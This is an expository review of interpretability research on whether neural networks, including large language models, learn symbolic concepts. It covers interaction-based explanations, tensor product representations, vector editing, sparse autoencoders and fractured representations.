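Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) present the group's most extensive evidence in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They studied four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, and a classifier of 3D objects on 100 motorbikes. They also studied language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 100 sentences about subjects such as monetary policy and public health. For the language models, the score was the log odds of the model's predicted next word or word fragment.

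Each photograph and each sentence had ten variables. In the sentences, the variables were words or phrases that the researchers had picked out as meaningful. In the photographs, they were blocks of the network's early activations. Zhang and colleagues divided these activations into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the highest average activity, and left the other 15 unmasked throughout.

With ten variables, there are about 2,000 possible AND and OR interactions. The average number of salient ones ranged from 10.2 in the sparsest network to 79.1 in the least sparse. To find out how much the rest mattered, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 largest effects for each input and used them, plus a constant, to reconstruct the scores of all its masked versions. The reconstruction accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.997).

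So for a ten-word problem, about 100 numbers can replace 1,024 with hardly any loss. This is a strong result about compression, but it doesn't test prediction, because the procedure used all 1,024 scores to find the effects. The procedure also favours short lists of effects, though Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a short one exists.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of salient interactions stayed roughly the same across model sizes, although small networks might have had few because they can't represent more, or many because they had learned the task badly. They conclude that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle" of what networks learn, and support this with a proof that it follows from two conditions on how the average score rises as more variables are unmasked.

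To test whether interactions recur across inputs, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of dictionary as Li and Zhang, but included OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in 50 faces with glasses and 68.7% of those in the 100 motorbikes. A random dictionary of that size would cover about 10%, since nine parts allow for about 1,000 AND and OR interactions. Recurrence is therefore common but far from complete. They did not try this test on sentences, and it is hard to see how they could, because words in the same position in different sentences need not be related.

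### Interactions shared between networks

Networks can be compared on the same sentence, however, and the group has done this several times. The comparison is less straightforward than Li and Zhang's experiments suggested, because an explanation that includes OR interactions is not unique. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the search for the shortest list twice on one sentence, from different random starting points, for each of two versions of BERT. Among the 100 strongest interactions of each type, the two runs shared 11% of the AND interactions and 16% of the OR interactions in the smaller version, and 18% and 21% in the larger one.

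The network did not change between runs, so most of these interactions cannot be *the* concepts that it used. The total that the search minimises is a convex function, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum, where no small adjustment can shorten the list even though a different list might be shorter. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who attribute the differences between runs to local minima. Either many different lists are almost equally short, or the search stopped too early. In both cases, sparsity does not identify a single explanation, and Chen and colleagues agree that it "is not enough".

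The solution is to explain several networks at once. The original search counts every effect in full, but the new one mainly counts the largest effect that each possible combination has in any of the networks. If one network already has a strong interaction between "green" and "hand", the same interaction in a second network adds little to the total, whereas a different interaction would add its full size. A smaller penalty on all the effects keeps the lists short.

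Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example sentence, comparing the 50 strongest interactions from each of the two versions of BERT. The old method found 16 interactions shared by both networks, and the new one found 25. The new method also found more shared interactions between two language models, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image classifiers of different designs. Its lists of interactions were slightly less sparse than the old method's.

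Some of this increase is expected because the new search favors interactions that the networks share. But each list must still reproduce its own network's scores, so no choice of lists could make two networks look alike if they responded to masking in entirely different ways. Chen and colleagues go further and suggest that each task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" that well-trained networks approach whatever their design.

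*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of language models. It covers more than a dozen, from BERT and early versions of LLaMA to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each pair, they chose a next word that both models rated highly and extracted interactions among ten words of the prompt. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with an effect of the same sign. The procedure they describe extracts interactions from each model separately and does not reward finding shared ones.

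Most interactions were not shared. For a typical prediction, a model shared between 2 and 22 interactions with the other model and had between 58 and 78 of its own. But the shared interactions had larger effects on average and involved fewer words. They also tended to push the score in the same direction, usually towards the chosen word, while the others largely cancelled each other out.

Lou and colleagues then calculated that the shared interactions account for between 61% and 77% of the score among the more advanced models, even for models from different companies. The share was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT, RoBERTa and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that language models converge on common patterns as they improve, though they say the reason is still unknown.

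The percentages depend on how one treats cancellation. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to the score, and the others are +5 and −4. The others add a net 1, so the shared interactions get credit for 3 out of 4, or 75%. If one adds up absolute values instead, they account for only 3 out of 12, or 25%. Lou and colleagues defend the first calculation by arguing that interactions that cancel behave like noise. This is reasonable for the intact prompt, but the interactions are also supposed to explain how the network responds to masking, and masking a few words can remove the +5 and leave the −4.

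The trend among models may also reflect how they were trained rather than how capable they are. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in gaps in a text, while the newer models learned to predict the next word. The evidence is also thin, with only 20 prompts from each of two collections of text. Lou and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not include the largest models or any closed commercial ones, and they looked at single words instead of whole answers.

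Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison of two pairs of language models in 2026 and also found a high proportion of shared interactions, especially among those involving one or two words. They drew no strong conclusion about combinations of eight or more words, which were very rare.

### Shapes on a Go board

If interactions are concepts, people might be able to learn them from a network that outperforms them. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, using KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. They studied its value network, which estimates the probability that white will win from a given position. They treated ten stones, five of each colour, as the variables and left the other stones in place.

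Go suits the method in one respect, because researchers can take a stone off the board instead of choosing a baseline value. An interaction among several stones then corresponds to a shape, and human players also describe positions in terms of shapes.

The interactions were sparse, with 80% to 85% of them negligible, but most of the salient ones involved many stones, and such large shapes are unlikely to recur in another game. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to positions in which one colour has far more stones than the other, which are common among the masked versions but rare in real games. The score levels off in these positions, so a fifth extra white stone adds much less than the first. Single-stone effects can't account for this, because each adds the same amount however many other stones there are. The explanation therefore has to include large combinations to correct the total.

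To remove these corrections, Zhou and colleagues subtracted from each score a number that depends only on how many more white stones than black ones are left. They learned these numbers together with the interactions, starting from the average score for each difference in stone count. They could also add a penalty on combinations of six or more stones. The large interactions became much weaker, and more than 90% of all interactions were negligible. The adjusted score is easier to explain, but some of its simplicity comes from the adjustment rather than from KataGo.

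Each position still had 100 to 250 salient interactions, which is too many to teach. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for groups of stones that appear together in many interactions. They gave each group a share of the effect of every interaction that contains it, in proportion to the group's size. For example, a group of three stones gets three fifths of the effect of a five-stone interaction. Professional players helped them choose 50 groups to examine.

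Some results matched the players' understanding. In one position, two three-stone groups each favoured white more than the four-stone group that combined them, and the players agreed that one of the white stones was a wasted move given the others. The players could not explain other results. In the same position, stones 6, 7 and 8 had a value of +1.00, in white's favour, while stones 3, 6 and 7 had a value of −1.15, in black's favour.

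Zhou and colleagues present such cases as possible new knowledge about Go, but the cases might instead be artefacts of the method. One test would be whether players who learn the shapes win more games, but the researchers did not run it. The professional players who judged the shapes were also co-authors.

### The group's own qualifications

Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with research on the roles of individual neurons or circuits. They hold that the network as a whole encodes each interaction, so {green, hand} has no particular location in it. They also argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions recur across networks and neurons do not. The claim that neurons do not recur is doubtful, since Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Dravid and others, *Rosetta Neurons*, that identified units in different image networks that respond to similar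 things.

In other respects, the group's claims are more modest than the word "concept" suggests. Li and Zhang say they have evidence that networks learned transferable concepts in most of the tasks studied, but no proof that networks must learn them. They also say it is "still hard to say" that interactions are the essential explanation of a network. Ren and colleagues describe interactions as causes of the output, by which they mean a relationship between the network's input and output, not between things in the world. A network may treat a wheel and a light as joint evidence for a motorbike without representing anything about how motorbikes work.

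The explanations also cover only the variables the researchers selected. In a sentence of 30 words, the interactions among ten of them describe what happens when those ten are masked and the other 20 stay in place. Chen and colleagues state this limit. They also checked some sentences made up of 15 word fragments, using every fragment as a variable, which takes 32,768 masked versions of each sentence. The salient interactions still matched the scores well.

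Zhang and colleagues go furthest in acknowledging the limits of their method in their 2026 paper. They write that AND-OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" and that the network may contain patterns of other kinds, which their method translates into combinations of inputs. They compare the interactions found in text to phrases that the network has learned, but warn that these may not match human intuition. They also accept that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". A list of interactions matches the network's scores for one input and its masked versions, and a new input needs its own list.

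## The case that symbolic structure exists inside the network's vectors

Interactions like {green, hand} describe how a network responds to masking. Other researchers look for symbols inside the network by asking whether its activation vectors are built from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words.

### The binding problem

Much research on these vectors assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept has its own vector and that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (4, 3). So does "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition doesn't matter. A network that worked like this could not distinguish the two sentences, or 4 − 7 from 7 − 4.

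A network has to represent both which things are present and which position each one occupies, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. It could use separate, unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but McCoy and colleagues point out that a language model would then need a vector for every combination of a word and a position. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would also apply, since the vector for "cats as subject" would not contain "cats" as a part.

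### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's solution was to give each position its own vector. In a tensor product representation, each element of a structure is called a filler and each position is called a role. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

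Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. Each cell below lists the two rows of a grid:

| Sentence | Subject grid | Object grid | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The sums differ, and the parts of each can be recovered. Averaging the two numbers in each row of the first sum gives (1, 2), so the subject is "cats". Taking half the difference between them gives (3, 1), so the object is "dogs". This procedure, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. "Cats" has the same vector, (1, 2), in both sentences, so it is a reusable part.

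A trained network's vectors could have this structure without looking like it, because training might stretch, rotate or shift them. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow for one further step:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication that produces a grid, and E is the final vector. W is a table of weights that turns the summed grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a fixed offset. Several rival schemes for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of this formula, so a good fit shows only that the network uses some scheme from this family, not which one.

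### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues test the idea with a method called DISCOVER. Their first example is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. The network's encoder turns a list such as Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The vector must contain the letters and their order, since it is the decoder's only input, but how it represents them remains unknown.

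The method has three steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles. The fillers here are the letters, and the roles are some way of describing their positions.
2. Fit the formula. A computer adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list in a training set.
3. Substitute the result. For new lists, the decoder receives the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, and the researchers count how often it still produces the entire correct output.

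The formula is restrictive enough to fail. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the one for Q S, plus the one for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. An arbitrary network has no reason to obey such equations. McCoy and colleagues tried five kinds of role on ten copies of the reversing network:

| Role scheme | Role of Z in the list Q M Z C | Result |
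| --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional | third from the left and second from the right | at least 99.98% correct in every copy |
| Right-to-left | second from the right | nearly as good |
| Left-to-right | third from the left | poor |
| Neighbours | between M and C | worse than bidirectional |
| Bag-of-words | the same role as every other letter | poor |

Counting from the right probably works better than counting from the left because the network has to output the last letter first. The bag-of-words scheme fails, which confirms that a plain sum of letter vectors is not enough.

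They then repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. The bidirectional formula averaged 0.973 in the weakest of the 12 settings and more than 0.99 in the other 11. The bidirectional scheme beat the neighbour scheme every time despite having only 21 roles to the neighbour scheme's 729, so having more numbers to adjust can't alone explain the fit.

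The bag-of-words formula did reasonably well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order. The networks seem to rely on positional structure mainly when the task requires it.

### Sentences in large language models

A large language model is harder to test because it has no single vector for a sentence. It splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop because its vector can contain information from all the text before it. They studied seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

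For each model, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector of its full stop, then gave that network the formula's vector instead. With sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect for every model and layer tested. For lists of nouns, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the real ones.

With more complicated sentences, the formula did better than the real vectors, often by a wide margin. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly, and that the formula supplies a clean version. They take this as evidence for limitivism, their view that networks are only approximately symbolic. However, a less interesting reason for part of the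 gap is that the formula starts from the correct words in the correct positions, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has lost.

These tests show that the information is in the vectors, but not that the language model uses it, because a different network did the reconstructing. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS, in which the model itself had to work from the substituted vectors. It covered four domains that people have long described in symbolic terms:

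- arithmetic, with problems like 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, with syllogisms about groups such as gamblers and painters
- computer code, where the model had to predict the output of a short Python program
- language, where it had to make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question.

They replaced the problem's vectors at every token in all 25 layers, leaving only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then produced its answer from these replacements.

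The best formula assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones in the problem, in roles suited to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would include "spy" in a role that combines the position of "spy" (subject noun) with that of "poet" (object noun). With this formula, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36% of its normal level on all six tasks, though that level was not always high, as GPT-OSS normally solved only 76% of the syllogisms. Formulas in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse.

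### Moving a word by editing vectors

If a vector is a sum of parts, researchers should be able to replace one part without changing the others. To change the list Q M Z into Q M U, they subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and add the formula's vector for "U in third place". This changes every number in the network's vector slightly. They then put the edited vector back into the network.

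The same arithmetic can move a word. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues subtract "clever" in the role of subject adjective and add "clever" in the role of object adjective. The model then responds as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some of the structural edits were quite elaborate:

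| Edit | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Moving a relative clause, such as "who helped the spy", could also require a verb inside it to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change.

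Replacing one word with another worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's own vector, but moving a word also required editing the vectors of later tokens. This suggests that information about structure is spread across the sentence.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits depend on grammar or only move words to new positions, using pairs of edits that change word order in the same way. Moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but the two nouns' grammatical roles differ between the sentences. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would work on the other.

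Edits applied to the right sentence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases like "behind the tutor". The result was less clear with relative clauses, where one type of swapped edit succeeded 61% of the time. GPT-OSS is therefore sensitive to grammatical structure, but plain word order seems to account for part of the result.

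### Pairings that the formula has not seen

The formula could fit well even if the vectors shared no reusable parts. With enough free parameters, it might store one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object".

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairings when fitting the formula, then tested it on lists that contained them. In the letter experiments, for example, the lists used for fitting never had A in first place or C in third. If the network had a separate code for each pairing, fitting the formula to the other pairings would not reveal the missing codes. At best, the formula could identify the leftover letters and arrange them at random. Four unseen pairings allow 24 arrangements, so it would be right about 4% of the time.

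The formula did far better than this for every network except one design on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also checked the test on artificial networks whose structure they knew. The formula generalised when the network combined fillers and roles systematically and failed otherwise. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because it concerns the difference between a symbol and a mere label.

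The researchers withheld the pairings from the formula, but the networks had seen them all in training, so the result does not show that the networks themselves can handle new combinations. In earlier experiments by Kim and Linzen in 2020, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the combinations a network has seen without preparing it for others. If so, a network can have the parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for and still lack the systematicity those parts were supposed to explain.

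### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that the experimenter supplies the roles. McCoy and colleagues wrote down the roles that a linguist or programmer would expect, such as "subject adjective" for GPT-OSS, and checked whether they fitted. They reply that they are studying how a vector encodes information rather than what information it contains. Using tasks where the content is obvious lets them avoid the difficult problem of discovering it. They also note that Soulos and others built a version in 2020 that finds the roles itself, although McCoy and colleagues did not use it here. The reply is reasonable, and the schemes that failed show that choosing the roles doesn't guarantee success. But the method can't yet be applied to ordinary prose, where nobody knows the right roles in advance.

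A related objection is that the tasks favour symbols. A short conventional program could solve all of them perfectly, and a network that solves them must represent order somehow. McCoy and colleagues accept that their results do not cover most natural-language tasks, which they describe as only partly systematic and better handled by networks than by any known symbolic program. They add that networks' departures from exact symbols may be useful, because they could let a network combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge.

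The formula may also contain more structure than the network does. If a network recorded only each letter's position from the left, a bidirectional formula would still fit it perfectly, because the formula could learn to ignore the position from the right. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that finding out exactly what a network encodes would require removing parts of the formula until any further removal made the fit worse. They did not do this, because they wanted only to show that some formula of this kind fits. The GPT-OSS results therefore don't show that all 25 layers contain everything in the formula, even though the same roles worked for every layer.

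The formula can also leave out information that the network encodes. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted similar formulas to the vectors that three language models produced at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The formulas accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these vectors, compared with over 90% for models designed to produce sentence vectors. Even for very simple sentences, then, the formula may miss much of what a language model stores at the full stop.

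The part of the vectors that the formula captures affects the models' behaviour. In activation patching, a standard experiment, researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. After "the actor will see the student", a model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". If the right vector is copied in from a sentence about a linguist, the model outputs "linguist" instead. Zhang and McCoy produced the same kind of change by using their formula to calculate the difference between the two vectors. Across layers and positions, the effects had correlations above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in all three models.

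### A board game as a test case

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, are more cautious about what a good fit means. They studied OthelloGPT, a network trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. Its input is only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", but earlier research had shown that its vectors contain the state of the whole board. A linear probe, which is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, can read off the state of each square. Covering the board takes 192 such sums, one for each of the three possible states (empty, own piece or opponent's piece) of each of the 64 squares.

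Lee and colleagues replaced the linear probes with one that treats squares as roles and their states as fillers. Like the linear probes, it was 99% accurate, but it had only 58% as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a general-purpose method reduced their accuracy to 85%. When they used the new probe to edit the state of a square, the network's predictions of legal moves changed almost exactly as the rules require.

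They also ran a control on artificial vectors in which each combination of square and state had its own random code, so combinations with the same square or state had no component in common. Their probe was 99% accurate on these vectors as well. Reading information out through roles and fillers therefore does not prove that the vectors are built from them.

The difference was in the role vectors that the probe learned. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the role vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than in the control. So the network has some structure beyond 192 separate codes. Lee and colleagues still decline to say that it represents the board as a tensor product, and they agree that one has to know what structure to look for.

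McCoy and colleagues partly address this problem. Their method reconstructs the network's vectors instead of only reading from them, and the test on unseen pairings is designed to detect separate codes. OthelloGPT shows why that test is needed.

### Variables in a reasoning task

The evidence so far concerns how networks store structure. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps by which a network uses that structure. They gave the language model Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made of random words, such as "cup tree cup" and "pen sky pen", followed by an incomplete one, such as "car hat". These examples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "car". With an ABB pattern, it would be "hat". The model was right 95% of the time. Because the words are random, it can't rely on having seen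 them together before.

The relevant parts of the model are its attention heads, small components that let one token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head, which work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. If the third word matches the first, they mark it as an A, and if it matches the second, as a B.
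- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use these marks to predict which variable comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that this variable stands for in the incomplete example.

The evidence comes from interventions by Yang and colleagues, who built pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. They copied the output of individual heads from one prompt to the other and measured how far the model shifted towards the answer for the first prompt's pattern. A fairly small set of heads caused this shift. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers instead, it fell to zero only after almost all the heads in the model were disabled.

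The variables are not perfectly abstract. The heads' outputs were similar whenever the variable was the same, but they also kept some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model approximates symbol processing, and suggest that these traces might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. Their result agrees with limitivism, though they used a different method and model.

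In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when such mechanisms appear. They trained small networks from scratch on a similar task, then swapped the internal code for "A" with the code for "B" and recorded the flip rate, or how often the network switched to the answer for the other pattern. A high flip rate indicates that the network relies on an abstract variable.

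The result depended on the variety of the training data. With 200 training examples the flip rate was close to zero, and with 100,000 it was 100%. In another experiment, some words appeared only as A or only as B during training. As the share of such words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, although accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed near its maximum, because the networks could now answer correctly by memorizing which words were As. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on ordinary questions when only one of them uses variables, and telling them apart requires an intervention or a test that reverses the words' usual roles.

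The design of the network mattered much less. Even a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention heads, had a flip rate of 100% when the data were varied enough, though how it does this is unknown. Li and Webb also found that some networks trained on a small vocabulary first used a statistical shortcut and developed variables only after much more training. Their small networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found, because they had symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern in a different way, without the other two kinds of head.

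### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods start with a structure that the researcher already has in mind. To find concepts without choosing them in advance, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small, separate network that they train on the activation vectors of a large one, usually a language model.

The reason for using one is that single units are hard to interpret. A language model seems to represent more concepts than it has units, so each unit responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's vector x as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

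x ≈ b + Σ z_f · d_f, summed over all features f.

Each feature f has a fixed direction d_f, a vector with as many entries as x. The number z_f is how active the feature is, and b is a fixed offset. Training balances keeping the rebuilt vector close to the original against keeping few features active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give the feature a label, such as "baseball".

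On this view, many of these features are concepts in roughly the symbolic sense. They are discrete in that most are completely off at any moment, though an active feature can vary in strength. They are reusable because the same direction represents the concept in every text where it occurs.

A label based on examples is only a guess about what a feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that activation alone does not establish a causal role, so researchers have to change the feature, which is called steering, and measure the effect. In the best-known example, from a 2024 study by Templeton and others, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a language model keep bringing up the bridge.

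*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a more controlled test, using a sparse autoencoder variant that learns groups of related directions instead of single ones. One group in the language model Mistral-7B corresponded to the months. In prompts where the model gave a month name a probability of 86.1%, removing the group's contribution lowered this to 40.9%. In prompts where the probability was 5.6%, adding the group raised it to 78.7%. Random vectors and vectors from other groups had little effect in either case. The group therefore influences what the model writes about months, but the remaining 40.9% suggests that the model has other ways to produce them.

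Steering has also had disappointing results. On AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and others introduced in 2025, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this was partly because of how people had chosen and labelled the features. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their posts by topic, and looked for features active in posts with a certain tag and inactive in others. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature.

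Features chosen this way steered the model nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Asking the model to write about the topic still worked better, though Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their result shows that some features have the effects their labels describe. It is weak evidence about a typical feature, because they selected the best from a very large number.

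Evidence that different models share features is weaker. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), autoencoders trained on different models seem to find some of the same concepts, but which finer-grained concepts they find depends on the text used to train them.

Sparse autoencoders also do not solve the binding problem. A list of active features for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" does not show which animal is chasing the other, unless there are separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Zhang and McCoy showed how the two approaches might fit together. They calculated an autoencoder from their fitted formulas, without the usual training, and gave it one feature for each pairing of a word and a position. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders did. Its features for "actor as subject"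 and "actor as object" are separate, but both are built from the same vector for "actor".

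## The case that networks manage without discrete concepts

A sceptic can accept that a formula built from symbols approximates a network's vectors and still deny that symbols explain how the network works. Eliminativists have long argued this way. In a 2010 paper that McCoy and colleagues quote, McClelland and others called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

Training corrects only a network's output. A network can produce the right output in a vast number of ways, and few of them use one reusable part for each concept. The network might handle a single idea through several unrelated mechanisms, or rely on many rules of thumb that each cover a few cases. Some of what it represents may also vary smoothly, with no point at which one concept ends and the next begins. There is evidence for all three possibilities, but some of it is much stronger evidence against symbolic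 concepts than the rest.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept, such as counting, through disconnected mechanisms, one for apples and another for bricks. They call it entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it. They compare such representations to spaghetti code, where a programmer has pasted the same logic into many files with small differences. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce these representations even when the network's outputs are perfect.

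The two skull networks illustrate this. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running the network on every position draws the whole picture. Recording one hidden unit at every position gives a picture of what that unit computes. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Kumar and colleagues converted it to an ordinary layered design, made a copy with random weights, and trained the copy to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error in small steps.

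The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the evolved network, the symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides don't match in any of the 12 layers before the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights one at a time, some weights in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while the weights in the trained copy only distorted the picture.

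The trained copy may have unified concepts that are each spread over many units, as Smolensky would expect. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the disorder remained when they looked at the activations along other directions and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. But these are fairly simple changes of viewpoint, so they might not have revealed a more complicated code.

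A more serious limitation is that the network had to learn only one picture of a skull, so it had little to gain from representing symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on a huge number of skulls might make the network unify what it had learned, but they did not test this. The fracture would count strongly against symbolic concepts only if it also appeared in a network that had good reason to reuse its parts.

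### Can training avoid the fracture?

Two follow-ups suggest that gradient descent can do better. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained similar networks and then repeatedly removed hidden units that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units were clearer and more symmetrical. Other ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

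Their result supports the claim that trained networks contain redundant copies, but it also suggests that a tidier solution was partly present beneath them. To calculate their scores, they changed each weight slightly, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull, and counted the share of weights that passed. These scores need careful interpretation because a weight passes if it controls something meaningful, like the mouth, but also if it does almost nothing.

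In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the researchers who proposed the fracture hypothesis, changed how a network is trained. They trained a second, smaller network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when this was hard to do. In networks that drew a butterfly, this made the hidden units much more regular and more often symmetrical, though not from every random starting point.

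They also tested whether regular representations help a network to learn. The task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 like the hours on a clock. It has 9,312 problems, and the network trained on half of them. Networks usually memorise the training half quickly, get nearly everything else wrong for a long time, and then start to solve the other half, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, is the usual way to speed this up. The table gives the median number of training steps before the network solved at least 99% of the unseen problems:

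| Training method | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Neither weight decay nor compression | 1,255,000 |
| Weight decay only | 98,000 |
| Compression only (best version) | 11,000 |
| Both (best version) | 8,000 |

Two of the eight runs in the third row never reached that point, and training a second network adds computation to each step. Part of the benefit seems to come from compression of any kind, because in some versions a second network with fixed random weights more than halved the number of steps.

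Still, this result counts against the view that networks do just as well without unified representations, but it supports symbolic concepts less than it seems to. The second network compressed the activations into two continuous variables, so the experiment favored regular representations, which can be continuous, like a smooth curve, rather than discrete.

### Signs of fracture in large models

The evidence from large language models is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 how many things a person has if they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Addition should not depend on which objects are added, so they infer that the model used different mechanisms for the two questions.

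GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may still be there, since the skull shows that a fractured network can have perfect outputs. This is true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour, because errors support it but their absence doesn't count against it. Settling the matter would require looking inside the model.

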